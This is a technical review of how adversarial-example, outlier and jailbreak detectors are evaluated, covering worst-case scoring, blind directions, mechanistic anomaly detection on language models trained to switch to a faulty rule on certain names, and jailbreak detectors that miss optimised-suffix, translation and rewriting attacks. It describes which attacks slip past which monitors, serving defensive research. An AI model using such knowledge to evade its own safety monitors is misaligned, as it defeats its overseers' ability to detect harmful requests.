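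Confidence is difficult to vary without also varying perturbation size. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Detection beyond Image Space*, found that the two are linked, and built a detector with one part for pixel traces and another for confidence traces. *ML-LOO* (2019) compares low-confidence PGD at a budget of 0.005 with high-confidence PGD at a budget of 0.03, so a difference between those results could come from either confidence or size.

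Text attacks show a similar effect when only the stopping rule changes. Most word-substitution attacks stop as soon as the classifier's answer flips. Yin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ADDMU*, let TextFooler and three other attacks continue until the wrong answer reached a set probability, usually 90%. They then compared several detectors, including one that flags low confidence and one that flags high perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model rates the text. These are the results for TextFooler, in percent:

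| Dataset and detector | TPR at 10% FPR: ordinary → continued | AUROC: ordinary → continued |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, low confidence | 64.0 → 31.2 | 88.0 → 81.9 |
| Film reviews, perplexity | 31.2 → 41.9 | 72.4 → 80.6 |
| News topics, low confidence | 95.2 → 82.0 | 97.5 → 91.5 |
| News topics, perplexity | 76.1 → 83.3 | 91.1 → 93.9 |

On film reviews, the order reverses when measured at a 10% false positive rate, but not when measured by AUROC. On news topics, it reverses on both measures. Continuing the attack probably changes more words, which would raise perplexity, so the size of the change may matter here too.

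Yin and colleagues overstate the problem when they describe two existing detectors as worse than random guessing on the continued attacks. They base this on F1, which combines the TPR with the share of alarms that are correct, and they treat 50% as chance. At a 10% FPR, with equal numbers of clean and attacked texts, guessing would give an F1 of about 17%. On film reviews, one of the detectors had an F1 of 45.0% and an AUROC of 81.5%, which is mediocre but far better than guessing.

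### Counting an image as caught only if every attack is caught

MEAD combines the attacks through a worst-case rule. For each clean image, the tester runs every attack in a group with the same norm and budget and discards any altered image that doesn't fool the classifier. The detector gets credit only if it flags all the rest. Here is an invented image with an alarm threshold of 0.5:

| Objective | Fools the classifier? | Detector's score | Result |
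|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Yes | 0.91 | Caught |
| KL divergence | Yes | 0.84 | Caught |
| Fisher–Rao | No | 0.40 | Discarded |
| Gini | Yes | 0.35 | Missed |

The detector caught two of the three successful attacks on this image, but the image counts as a miss. In effect, each image receives the lowest score among its successful attacks. This scoring is stricter than reporting the worst attack type, as some tests of language-model detectors do, because the worst attack can differ from image to image.

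At the largest L1 budget, LID's AUROC was at least 83.8% on each objective separately but only 54.9% under the worst-case rule, so it must have missed different images for different objectives. On CIFAR-10, MagNet's results under the worst-case rule were never more than 2.2 points below its lowest result on a single objective, which suggests that it missed largely the same images each time.

The rule also gets harder to satisfy as the tester adds attacks. If a detector catches each attack 90% of the time and its misses are independent, it catches every attack in a group of four 66% of the time, and every attack in a group of thirteen 25% of the time. MEAD's L1 groups contain four attacks. On CIFAR-10, its L∞ groups contain twelve or thirteen, because they include FGSM and BIM as well as PGD, each with four objectives. A lower worst-case score under L∞ therefore doesn't show that L∞ changes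 are harder to detect.

A detector can score higher under the worst-case rule than on one of the attacks alone. Under L1, feature squeezing averaged 75.4% in the combined test and 73.5% on Gini. Granese and colleagues explain that the two tests cover different images. Suppose Gini fools the classifier on seven of ten images and the detector catches five of those seven, or 71%. Cross-entropy fools the classifier on all ten, and the detector catches all ten. The three images on which Gini failed now count as caught, so the combined result is eight out of ten, or 80%. A worst-case figure is a lower bound only if every test covers the same images.

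### Norms, budgets and the overall leader

These are the worst-case AUROCs for the five detectors, in percent. The overall figure is the average of four groups: L1, L2, L∞ and a spatial attack that shifts and rotates the image.

| Detector | CIFAR-10: L1 | L2 | L∞ | Spatial | CIFAR-10 overall | MNIST overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSS | 62.9 | 64.0 | 71.9 | 88.5 | 71.8 | 90.7 |
| Feature squeezing | 75.4 | 74.9 | 52.7 | 62.7 | 66.4 | 72.8 |
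| MagNet | 49.6 | 50.9 | 78.0 | 79.9 | 64.6 | 93.4 |
| LID | 50.8 | 63.5 | 53.8 | 88.0 | 64.0 | 85.4 |
| KD-BU | 50.9 | 59.0 | 36.8 | 65.4 | 53.0 | 51.5 |

NSS has the highest overall figure on CIFAR-10, and MagNet has the highest on MNIST. But a quarter of the overall figure comes from the spatial attack, which fooled the CIFAR-10 classifier on only 24% of images. Without that attack, feature squeezing would lead on CIFAR-10 with 67.7%, ahead of NSS at 66.3%. MagNet's lead on MNIST also depends on the measure. To catch 95% of the attacked images, it raised false alarms on 29.8% of clean ones, slightly more than NSS at 29.3%.

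Granese and colleagues conclude that L∞ attacks are the hardest to detect and that larger changes are easier to detect than smaller ones. The first claim holds for feature squeezing and KD-BU on CIFAR-10, but not for NSS or MagNet, which both detected L∞ attacks better than L1 or L2 attacks. The second claim is generally reasonable but has exceptions. On MNIST, for example, LID's AUROC on cross-entropy attacks fell from 89.6% to 77.5% as the L1 budget grew from 5 to 40.

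The separate L∞ budgets show how much one extra attack can matter. Again these are worst-case AUROCs on CIFAR-10, in percent:

| L∞ budget | Attacks in the group | NSS | MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03125 | FGSM, BIM, PGD | 83.0 | 58.6 |
| 0.0625 | FGSM, BIM, PGD | 96.0 | 74.6 |
| 0.125 | The same three and Square | 9.4 | 87.0 |
| 0.25 | FGSM, BIM, PGD | 97.3 | 97.0 |
| 0.3125 | The same three and CW | 63.2 | 52.6 |
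| 0.5 | FGSM, BIM, PGD | 82.5 | 98.0 |

NSS scores an AUROC of only 9.4% at a budget of 0.125 because of Square, not the budget. The score is the same whichever objective the other attacks use, so NSS must rate most Square images as more normal than clean ones. MagNet can detect Square images, but its AUROC drops to nearly 50% when CW is added to the group. High scores at the larger budgets are less impressive than they look, since a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker change every pixel by half the brightness range.

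All these results assume an attacker who doesn't know which detector is in use. Each objective depends only on the classifier's probabilities, not on the detector's score. The "worst case" is therefore the worst of a fixed list of attacks, and an attacker who also tried to lower the detector's score might find a worse one.

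## Anomaly detectors that were not built for attacks

Many systems have a detector for natural outliers, which are unaltered inputs that differ from anything in the training data, such as a photograph of a cat sent to a program that reads X-rays. Attacked inputs are unusual too, so a good outlier detector might catch them without having trained on an attack.

An attacker could alter an X-ray so that the program misses a fracture, or alter the cat photograph so that the program confidently diagnoses one. An outlier detector should flag both altered images, but most studies test only one of these attacks.

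### Three ways to score unfamiliarity

Confidence-based scores assume that a classifier is less sure of its answer when the input is unfamiliar. The simplest is the probability of the top answer. The energy score uses the raw scores Z, before the classifier converts them into probabilities:

s(x) = −ln Σ꜀ exp(Z꜀(x))

Raw scores of 12 and 2 give the top class a probability of 0.99995, and so do raw scores of 4 and −6, because the probability depends only on the gap between them. The two inputs' energy scores are −12 and −4, so the input with the weaker raw scores looks less familiar. ODIN divides the raw scores by a large temperature and slightly changes the image before scoring it. ASH and SCALE rescale the network's internal activations before scoring, to make outliers easier to detect.

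Distance-based scores compare the input's features with those of the training images. One version uses the distance to the nearest training images, and another uses the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. Relative Mahalanobis distance takes the distance to the nearest class and subtracts the distance to the average of all the training images. If a dim photograph is 9 units from the nearest class and 8 from the overall average, its relative score is only 1, because most of what makes it unusual is unrelated to its class.

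A density-based detector uses a model to estimate how probable each image is and flags images with a low probability. It can fail badly even without an attacker. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (Yoon, Choi and colleagues, 2022) tested two such models, Glow and PixelCNN++, with CIFAR-10 photographs as the normal data and pictures of house numbers as the outliers. The AUROCs were 6.9% and 7.6%, so both models usually rated the house numbers as more normal than the photographs. Such models tend to give high probabilities to simple images, such as blurry or single-coloured ones.

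### Sixteen detectors against four attacks

Peter Lorenz and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors*. They attacked ordinary test images and scored them with 16 "post-hoc" detectors, which work on a classifier that is already trained. These are the AUROCs, in percent, for seven of the detectors on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 classifier:

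| Detector | PGD | PGD in a patch | FGSM | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 99.95 | 90.0 | 52.9 | 49.2 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 95.2 | 51.0 | 73.3 | 65.1 |
| Nearest neighbours | 55.7 | 48.4 | 68.4 | 58.1 |
| Top probability | 4.1 | 22.2 | 70.5 | 60.8 |
| Energy | 0.1 | 10.6 | 74.4 | 63.8 |
| ODIN | 0.9 | 15.9 | 72.6 | 65.5 |
| SCALE | 0.2 | 6.9 | 66.3 | 57.8 |

Mahalanobis distance ranks first of the 16 detectors on PGD and the patch attack, and last on FGSM and DeepFool. The energy score ranks first on FGSM and ODIN ranks first on DeepFool, yet both score PGD images as more normal than clean ones almost every time. Failed attacks can't explain much of this, because every attack fooled the classifier on at least 93% of the images. A similar reversal occurs on CIFAR-100, where ODIN scores 90.2% against 51.3% for Mahalanobis distance on FGSM, but 17.6% against 84.2% on PGD.

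The PGD and DeepFool results are consistent with how those attacks behave, since PGD produces high confidence and DeepFool makes small changes. The FGSM result is more surprising because Mahalanobis distance did well on FGSM in several earlier comparisons. In those comparisons, however, researchers had tuned the detector on FGSM examples. The patch result depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-100, Mahalanobis distance drops from first place to last, with an AUROC of 50.6%.

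Lorenz and colleagues conclude that only the two Mahalanobis detectors partly detect FGSM, PGD and patch attacks on ImageNet. This overstates the performance of the plain version, which is close to chance on FGSM. The relative version is more consistent, with an AUROC between about 75% and 86% on all four attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, though it falls to chance on patches on ImageNet. Plain Mahalanobis distance had a respectable AUROC of 84.5% on PGD on CIFAR-10, but it missed 47.8% of the attacked images at a threshold that let 95% of clean images through.

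Lorenz and colleagues didn't test whether this order also holds on natural outliers. They describe SCALE as state of the art on natural outliers, however, and its AUROC on PGD is 0.2%. They think detectors do well on natural outliers or on attacks but rarely on both.

However, the ranking of detectors on natural outliers also changes between benchmarks. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) tested 21 post-hoc detectors on outliers found inside ImageNet's own validation set. For every classifier, a Mahalanobis-type score was either the best or within 2.3 points of the best, while methods that rescale activations or weights were the weakest group. So the type of detector that does best on this benchmark also does best on PGD. SCALE, which leads on some other benchmarks of natural outliers, is one of the worst on PGD.

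The classifier makes a large difference too. *TriScore* (2026) introduces a detector that combines the energy score with two other checks, and tests it against an attack aimed only at the classifier. With a ResNet-50 classifier, 77.0% of the attacked inputs were both misclassified and undetected at a 5% false positive rate, compared with 16.3% with a Swin-T. Some of that gap could come from the attack fooling one classifier more often than the other, since inputs that the classifier still gets right don't count.

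### Attacked outliers that look familiar

The other kind of attack starts from an outlier. Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, took images that belonged to none of a CIFAR-10 classifier's classes and used PGD to push each one towards a randomly chosen class. The classifier's mean confidence was 0.99 on ordinary images and 0.53 on unaltered outliers, a gap that a confidence-based detector can easily use. The attack closed that gap by raising mean confidence on the outliers to 1.00.

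An attack that makes the classifier confident in a chosen label also removes the low confidence that the detector relies on, so an attacker can evade the detector without knowing it exists.

Sehwag and colleagues tested ODIN and a "calibrated" classifier, trained to spread its probability evenly across the classes when it sees an outlier. They set both thresholds so that 95% of ordinary images passed. Before the attack, ODIN caught more than 78% of the outliers from every source, and the calibrated classifier caught 83.5% of those from ImageNet. With pixel changes of up to 8/255, the detectors missed these shares of the attacked outliers, in percent:

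| Source of the outliers | ODIN | Calibrated classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Internet photographs | 81.6 | 42.5 |
| VOC12 photographs | 74.4 | 47.1 |
| ImageNet photographs | 68.8 | 46.4 |
| MNIST handwritten digits | 72.6 | 4.6 |
| Random noise | 0 | 20.9 |

The attack is the same in every row, but which detector does better depends on the images the attacker starts from. The calibrated classifier misses fewer outliers from the first four sources, while ODIN catches all the random noise. When Sehwag and colleagues ran ODIN on a different network, however, it missed attacked noise almost every time.

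Doubling the pixel limit to 16/255 raised ODIN's miss rate to at least 97.4% on every source except noise. The calibrated classifier's miss rate hardly changed and stayed well below 100% even when the attacker had no pixel limit. Sehwag and colleagues suspect that this classifier gives the attacker uninformative gradients, in which case a different search method might work better.

Training a classifier to resist attacks on ordinary images can leave it vulnerable to attacks on outliers. On a CIFAR-10 classifier trained this way, PGD reached its target class with 22.9% of ordinary images but 87.9% of random-noise images. *HALO* (2025) uses a toy problem with two normal classes and two regions of outliers to argue that a model has to train on attacked examples of both normal data and outliers. In *RODEO* (2025), an outlier detector trained without attacks scored 93.1 on unaltered data and 0.0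 under a 1,000-step PGD attack. Training with attacks lowered the first score to 87.4 and raised the second to 70.2.

### Searching for the outliers each detector misses

Very different detectors can look equally good when they are tested on a fixed set of outliers. Yoon and colleagues tested 11 detectors on telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs. All had AUROCs of at least 93.5%, and eight were above 98.5%. To find differences between the detectors, they searched for the outliers that each one would rate as most normal.

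The search makes small random changes to an outlier and checks the detector's score s after each one. It always keeps a change that lowers the score. If a change raises the score by Δ, the search still keeps it with probability

exp(−Δ / T)

With T = 1, the search keeps a change that raises the score by 1 about 37% of the time. Occasionally accepting a higher score helps it escape from images where every small change raises the score. After 2,000 steps, the researchers keep the image with the lowest score.

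They ran the search in three spaces: rotating, shifting, resizing and slanting the picture; changing its colours; and generating new house numbers with an image generator. They also ran a conventional attack with small pixel changes. These are the AUROCs, in percent, for five of the detectors:

| Detector | Unaltered | Small pixel changes | Rotation and shape | Colour | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
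| CSI | 99.8 | 63.0 | 94.0 | 99.2 | 89.3 |
| ATOM | 99.6 | 99.2 | 90.8 | 97.4 | 61.6 |
| SNGP | 99.4 | 9.6 | 76.1 | 89.2 | 48.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 99.3 | 58.1 | 74.7 | 48.4 | 16.9 |
| NAE | 93.5 | 90.0 | 75.5 | 70.4 | 0.5 |

The top four detectors on unaltered outliers score within half a point of each other there, but up to 90 points apart under small pixel changes. NAE, a type of autoencoder, ranks last of the 11 detectors on unaltered outliers, third under small pixel changes, and last again on generated images. SNGP, a classifier designed to be less certain far from its training data, is near-perfect on unaltered outliers but ranks last under small pixel changes.

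Training seems to explain some of the good results. ATOM was trained on attacked outliers and holds up best against small pixel changes. CSI was trained on images altered in ways similar to the rotation and colour searches, and Yoon and colleagues suggest this is why it does so well against them. Three other detectors trained to resist small pixel changes were much weaker against rotation and shape changes, with AUROCs between 56.5% and 75.3%. With photographs of faces as the outliers, though, CSI fell behind ATOM on generated images, with an AUROC of 48.4% against 77.1%.

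Each detector also made its own characteristic mistakes. Mahalanobis distance, for example, classified pink and cyan images as normal with high confidence. Detectors with similar designs tended to miss the same images, while CSI and a detector with a very different design each caught the other's worst misses.

### Blind directions

Some misses have a simple geometric cause. Suppose two thermometers measure the same tank, and a detector raises an alarm when they disagree. It will catch a large error in either thermometer alone, but raising both readings equally is a blind direction for this detector. If an attacker adds five degrees to both, the difference between them stays the same, so the detector raises no alarm, and a program that uses their average is wrong by five degrees.

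In general, let b be the attacker's change, J a matrix that describes how the detector's measurements respond to small changes, and u a list of how strongly each change affects the prediction the attacker cares about. A harmful blind direction is one where

J·b = 0 but u·b ≠ 0

For the thermometers, J = (1, −1), u = (½, ½) and b = (5, 5), so J·b is 0 and u·b is 5. The test is first-order, meaning it describes the effect of very small changes, so a larger change in the same direction might still raise an alarm if the detector isn't linear.

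*Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) looked for such directions in data from a hydraulic test rig with 17 sensor channels. Five numbers, such as the mean and maximum, summarize each channel, for a total of 85. The detector raises an alarm when a reading is too far from normal along the eight directions in which normal data vary least. Four other programs use the same data to predict the condition of the cooler, valve, pump and accumulator.

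The detector flagged 82.8% of random corruptions to a single channel, at a false positive rate of 3.18%. In a second analysis, an attacker controlled one to four channels and could rescale and shift each one. For 64.7% of the combinations of prediction task and channels, the attacker could change the channels in a direction that harmed the prediction and that the detector missed.

The detector had more blind spots when it used fewer directions. With four or fewer, at least 98.9% of the combinations were blind. An attacker with four channels can adjust eight settings, so some adjustments leave all four measurements unchanged. Eight measurements could in principle detect every adjustment, so the blind spots that remain with eight directions must result from which eight the detector uses. When it used all 85, no combinations were blind.

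A detector with no exact blind directions can still be vulnerable, because it may respond only faintly to changes in some directions. Chebolu and colleagues compared attacks on sets of one or two channels for which the detector had no exact blind direction. Random changes raised an alarm in a median of 95.9% of cases, compared with 36.5% for changes in the least visible direction. Two neural-network detectors also had no exact blind directions in 128 combinations of task and channels, but attacks that took the task into account still exposed at least 24 vulnerable combinations in every run.

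A detector can also miss an attack because it doesn't receive the part of the input that the attack changed. *TAD* (Debicha, Bauwens and colleagues, 2022) divided the features of network traffic into groups and trained a separate detector on each group. Half the test records were clean, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. Two of the detectors had the same kind of design and were both trained on FGSM. One had an accuracy of 99.8% on FGSM and 64.5% on DeepFool, while the other had 77.7% on FGSM and 96.7% on DeepFool.

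One of the nine detectors scored exactly 50% in 24 of 25 combinations of training and test data. Debicha and colleagues believe that most attacks alter only certain features, so a detector that uses other features has nothing to detect. This is plausible, especially since they didn't let the attacker change some features, such as the protocol type.

A detector can score 50% on an attack even when its features contain traces of that attack. One detector scored 50% on FGSM after training on FGSM alone, but 97.3% after training on a mixture of attacks. Its features did contain traces of FGSM, so the training on FGSM alone must have failed. A direct test would be to record which features each attack changes and compare them with the features each detector uses.

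### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for inputs that a model handles by an unusual internal process, whether or not the inputs look unusual. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, proposed the method using the example of a model that predicts what security cameras in a vault will show. Normally, the model predicts a picture of a diamond because the diamond will still be there. If a thief is about to swap it for a convincing fake, the model predicts the same picture for a different reason, and the detector should flag the difference.

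An adversarial example seems like a natural case for this approach. The picture looks like an ordinary dog, but the classifier presumably doesn't arrive at "cat" the way it does for real cats. ARC's plan requires a formal explanation of why the model normally behaves as it does, which ARC did not yet have. In experiments, researchers have used a simpler substitute that is close in practice to the distance-based detectors above. They record the model's internal activations on trusted inputs and flag new inputs whose activations are statistically unusual.

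EleutherAI, another non-profit research group, tried this on attacked images. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of about 0.8 with a standard image classifier, depending on the layer, but did no better than chance with a classifier trained to resist attacks. One possible reason is that this training keeps the classifier's activations stable when the image changes slightly, leaving the detector less to measure, but EleutherAI didn't test that. Another set of measurements, estimating how much each part of the network contributed to its answer, did slightly better than chance on the attack-resistant classifier. The experiment was exploratory and didn't include detector-aware attacks.

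Most of EleutherAI's work on the method used language models instead, and the unusual behaviour came from training, not from an attack. The researchers trained each model to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one set of names and to follow a faulty rule when it contained another. They fitted the detectors to easy questions with the first set of names, then tested whether the detectors could tell the two behaviours apart on harder questions with new names.

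Which detector worked best depended on the subject of the questions. With the language model Mistral 7B, a detector using Mahalanobis distance on the activations had an AUROC of 1.00 on questions about city populations, and a detector based on the contribution measurements had 0.80. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the activation detector had 0.57 and the contribution detector had 0.94.

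Detection also depended on the model. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, compared Mistral 7B with Llama 3.1 8B and found no detector that worked across all models and tasks. On arithmetic, the best AUROCs were close to 1 for both models. On city populations, the best was 0.99 for Mistral and 0.58 for Llama, even though Llama had learned to switch between the two behaviours.

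Johnston and colleagues found that detection depended heavily on how far apart the two behaviours were inside the model. They measured this as

S = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖² / Tr(Σ)

Here μ_A and μ_B are the average activations for the two behaviours, and Tr(Σ) is the total variance of the activations. No detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. One exception was a set of science questions where the correct answer was nearly always "true" for easy questions and "false" for hard ones.

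Among detectors that used activations, the scoring method made little difference. Across datasets and layers, results for Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those for a nearest-neighbour score and at 0.99 with those for a score based on a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into separate features. EleutherAI has since made this work a lower priority because these detectors might not reliably catch unusual model behaviour that matters in practice.

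## Jailbreak detectors: thresholds and reference data

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a language model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Jailbreaks usually have no perturbation budget. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) point out that people don't check the prompts, so an attacker gains little by making the change hard to see. They suggest limiting the attacker's computation instead. The attack they studied took 513,000 model evaluations.

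### Kinds of jailbreak

An optimised suffix is a string that a search program adds to a request to make the model more likely to comply. In rewriting attacks, a second language model rewords the request until it works. Persuasion attacks surround the request with reasons to comply. Translation and encoding attacks put the request into a language or cipher that the model's safety training barely covered. Many-turn attacks spread the request over a conversation, so that no single message has to look harmful. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), whose work informed the detectors Google uses with its Gemini models, say in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that they have not fully solved jailbreaks or many-turn conversations.

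### What the detectors measure

A perplexity filter flags text that a language model finds improbable. For a prompt of n tokens (words or pieces of words), the score is

ln PPL(x) = −(1/n) · Σᵢ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

A long prompt can hide a short string of gibberish. If 90 ordinary tokens have a perplexity of 10 and a 10-token suffix has one of 10,000, the perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 20. A windowed filter scores short stretches separately and uses the highest score, so it would detect the suffix's perplexity of 10,000.

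Jain and colleagues found that the windowed filter caught every suffix attack on five models but also flagged about 9% of ordinary prompts. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that perplexity works extremely well on unreadable attacks and poorly on readable ones, and warns of false alarms on code, web addresses and mathematics. Perplexity can also rate attacks as less suspicious than clean prompts. With Llama-2, *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUROC of 0.82 on AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts, and 0.007 on cipher prompts. The cipher prompts follow a fixed format, which makes them more predictable than clean ones.

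The other detectors use the inner workings of the model they protect. GradSafe, by Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *GradSafe*, pairs the prompt with the reply "Sure" and calculates how the model's weights would have to change to make that reply more likely. It compares this gradient with a stored average from unsafe prompts:

s(x) = average over k of cos(gₖ(x), gₖ(unsafe))

Each k is one row or column of a weight matrix. GradSafe uses only the rows and columns where unsafe prompts have similar gradients and safe prompts don't, and selects them using just two safe and two unsafe examples.

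*HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), designed for models that take both images and text, looks for signs that the model is about to refuse. At each layer, it translates the model's internal state at the last token into scores for words, then measures how closely those scores match a list of refusal words such as "sorry" and "cannot".

Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK) compares a prompt with a bank of 800 clean and 800 harmful reference prompts. At each layer, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, rank all 1,600 by their distance from the new prompt and record the average rank of the k nearest clean ones:

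r = (k + 1)/2 + (1/k) · Σⱼ mⱼ

Here mⱼ is the number of harmful references closer than the j-th nearest clean one. Suppose k is 3 and the nearest references, in order, are clean, harmful, clean, harmful, harmful, clean. The clean ones rank 1st, 3rd and 6th, so r is 3.3. If the three nearest references were all clean, r would be 2. MTK uses k = 10 and passes the ranks from all layers to an Isolation Forest, a standard outlier detector fitted to clean prompts. The forest flags any unusual pattern of ranks, not just high ranks.

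A linear probe, the simplest of these detectors, multiplies each number in the model's internal state by a weight and adds up the results. Developers fit the weights to labelled examples of clean and harmful prompts.

### The clean prompts that set the threshold

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested these four internal detectors and windowed perplexity on four small open models: Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna. They used twelve jailbreak families:

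- two kinds of optimised suffix, SAA and nanoGCG
- translation into Zulu
- AutoDAN
- two rewriting attacks
- three versions of a persuasion attack
- an attack that splits the request into parts
- two collections of jailbreak prompts.

The list includes no multi-turn attacks. MTK's reference bank and the probe's training data contained harmful requests but none of the jailbreaks in the test.

They first set each threshold for a 5% FPR on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. They then measured the FPR on ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real users, and finally set new thresholds on separate ToxicChat prompts. These are the results for Llama-2, in percent, with the TPR averaged over the twelve families:

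| Detector | FPR on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | TPR, Dolly threshold | TPR, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6 | 96.5 | 57.0 |
| Linear probe | 19.8 | 95.4 | 70.5 |
| GradSafe | 7.8 | 77.5 | 69.7 |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8 | 62.0 | 48.8 |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2 | 34.3 | 25.2 |

When the ToxicChat threshold replaces the Dolly threshold, MTK goes from 19 points ahead of GradSafe to 13 points behind it, although the detectors and attacks are the same. MTK caught more attacks with the Dolly threshold partly because it was flagging almost a quarter of real users' clean prompts. The comparison is fairer with the ToxicChat threshold because both detectors then have a false positive rate of about 5%.

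Setting the threshold on different reference data can make a detector catch far fewer attacks from a single family. Zhang and colleagues reported that MTK caught 95% of suffix attacks at a 5% FPR on Dolly. Tehabsim and colleagues came close to this with their own Dolly threshold, catching 39 of 42 nanoGCG prompts on Llama-2. With the ToxicChat threshold, they caught 18 of the same 42.

The gap is more likely to come from Dolly prompts scoring unusually low than from the small number of them. MTK's reference bank and the probe's training data both include other Dolly prompts, so new ones probably resemble that data especially closely. A threshold set on 200 prompts could produce an FPR of up to about 9% by chance, which could explain the results for GradSafe and HiddenDetect in the table but not the others. When Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold on equally small samples from ToxicChat,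 its FPR was still lower than with the Dolly threshold.

Updating the language model can also make a threshold wrong. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept a probe and its threshold fixed while replacing the underlying model. In the worst case, the FPR rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 main comparisons. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the scores keep their order but more clean prompts cross the threshold. Resetting the threshold on clean prompts brought the FPR back to its target in the nine comparisons where Shire and Kim tested it.

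### High AUROC, almost no detection

Even with a threshold that suits real users, a detector can rank an attack family highly and catch almost none of it. These are MTK's results at the ToxicChat threshold, with AUROC first and TPR second:

| Family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA (suffix) | 0.942, 11.4% | 0.918, 0.2% | 0.981, 100% | 0.850, 2.6% |
| Zulu (translation) | 0.902, 3.4% | 0.975, 75.2% | 0.958, 68.8% | 0.866, 10.8% |
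| AutoDAN | 0.969, 93.6% | 0.984, 95.6% | 0.925, 10.8% | 0.961, 74.4% |
| PAIR (rewriting) | 0.936, 76.8% | 0.956, 82.8% | 0.977, 90.6% | 0.939, 72.6% |
| Mean of all twelve | 0.935, 57.0% | 0.962, 74.2% | 0.943, 60.8% | 0.912, 55.4% |

On Llama-3, a random SAA prompt has a 91.8% chance of scoring higher than a random clean prompt, but the detector catches only one SAA prompt in 500.

Suppose 100 clean prompts have scores from 1 to 100, one at each score, and the detector flags any prompt that scores above 95. It flags five clean prompts, so its false positive rate (FPR) is 5%.

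1. Every prompt in family A scores 94.5. Each one beats 94 of the 100 clean prompts, so the AUROC is 0.94. None of them passes 95, so the TPR is zero.
2. In family B, 60% of the prompts score above 100 and the rest score 80.5. The AUROC is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92, slightly lower than for family A, but the TPR is 60%.
3. Lowering the threshold to 94 adds one false alarm. The TPR for family A jumps from zero to 100%, while the TPR for family B stays at 60%.

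The SAA prompts on Llama-2 behave much like family A. Their AUROC of 0.942 means that, on average, 5.8% of clean prompts score higher than an SAA prompt. At the threshold Tehabsim and colleagues used, the FPR was 5.4% and the TPR was 11.4%. When they lowered the threshold until the FPR reached 7.6%, the TPR rose to 100%. They measured the FPR on 500 clean prompts, so the lower threshold produced only 11 more false alarms.

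A result this sensitive could easily change with a different sample of clean prompts, as Tehabsim and colleagues note for SAA on Llama-2. They consider the near-total miss on Llama-3 more stable. If the scores of clean and attacked prompts had followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.918 would have meant a TPR of about 63% at a 5% FPR. The low TPR therefore comes from where the SAA scores lie as well as how well the detector ranks them.

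The scores might be closely bunched because the original SAA prompts all contain the same request and differ mainly in their suffixes. To test this, Tehabsim and colleagues combined the attack with 850 different requests. MTK still caught only 11.2% on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3. Without the suffix, it caught 93.5% and 96.9%, so the suffix caused MTK to miss the prompts on these two models.

### The worst detector on average can be the best on one family

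Windowed perplexity has a mean AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.60 over the twelve families, depending on the model. On SAA, however, it is perfect on three of the four models. These are the results for SAA, again with AUROC first and TPR at a nominal 5% FPR second:

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.942, 11.4% | 0.918, 0.2% | 0.981, 100% | 0.850, 2.6% |
| GradSafe | 0.957, 81.2% | 0.832, 0.8% | 0.849, 1.2% | 0.930, 29.8% |
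| HiddenDetect | 0.765, 0% | 0.090, 0% | 0.438, 0% | 0.892, 1.8% |
| Linear probe | 0.882, 0.2% | 0.586, 0% | 0.968, 46.6% | 0.885, 0% |
| Windowed perplexity | 1.000, 100% | 1.000, 100% | 1.000, 100% | 0.726, 25.2% |

The low TPRs in this table have different causes. On Llama-3, HiddenDetect usually scores SAA prompts as less suspicious than benign ones (AUROC 0.090), so no sensible threshold would help. On Llama-2, MTK ranks the prompts well but needs a slightly lower threshold. GradSafe's AUROC on Llama-2 is only 0.015 higher than MTK's, but it catches seven times as many SAA prompts.

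A stricter limit on false alarms also changes the overall ranking of detectors. At a nominal 1% FPR on Llama-2, windowed perplexity caught 17.1% of attacks on average and MTK caught 12.5%, even though MTK had the higher mean AUROC (0.935 versus 0.574). No internal detector caught more than 41.6% on average on any model at this limit.

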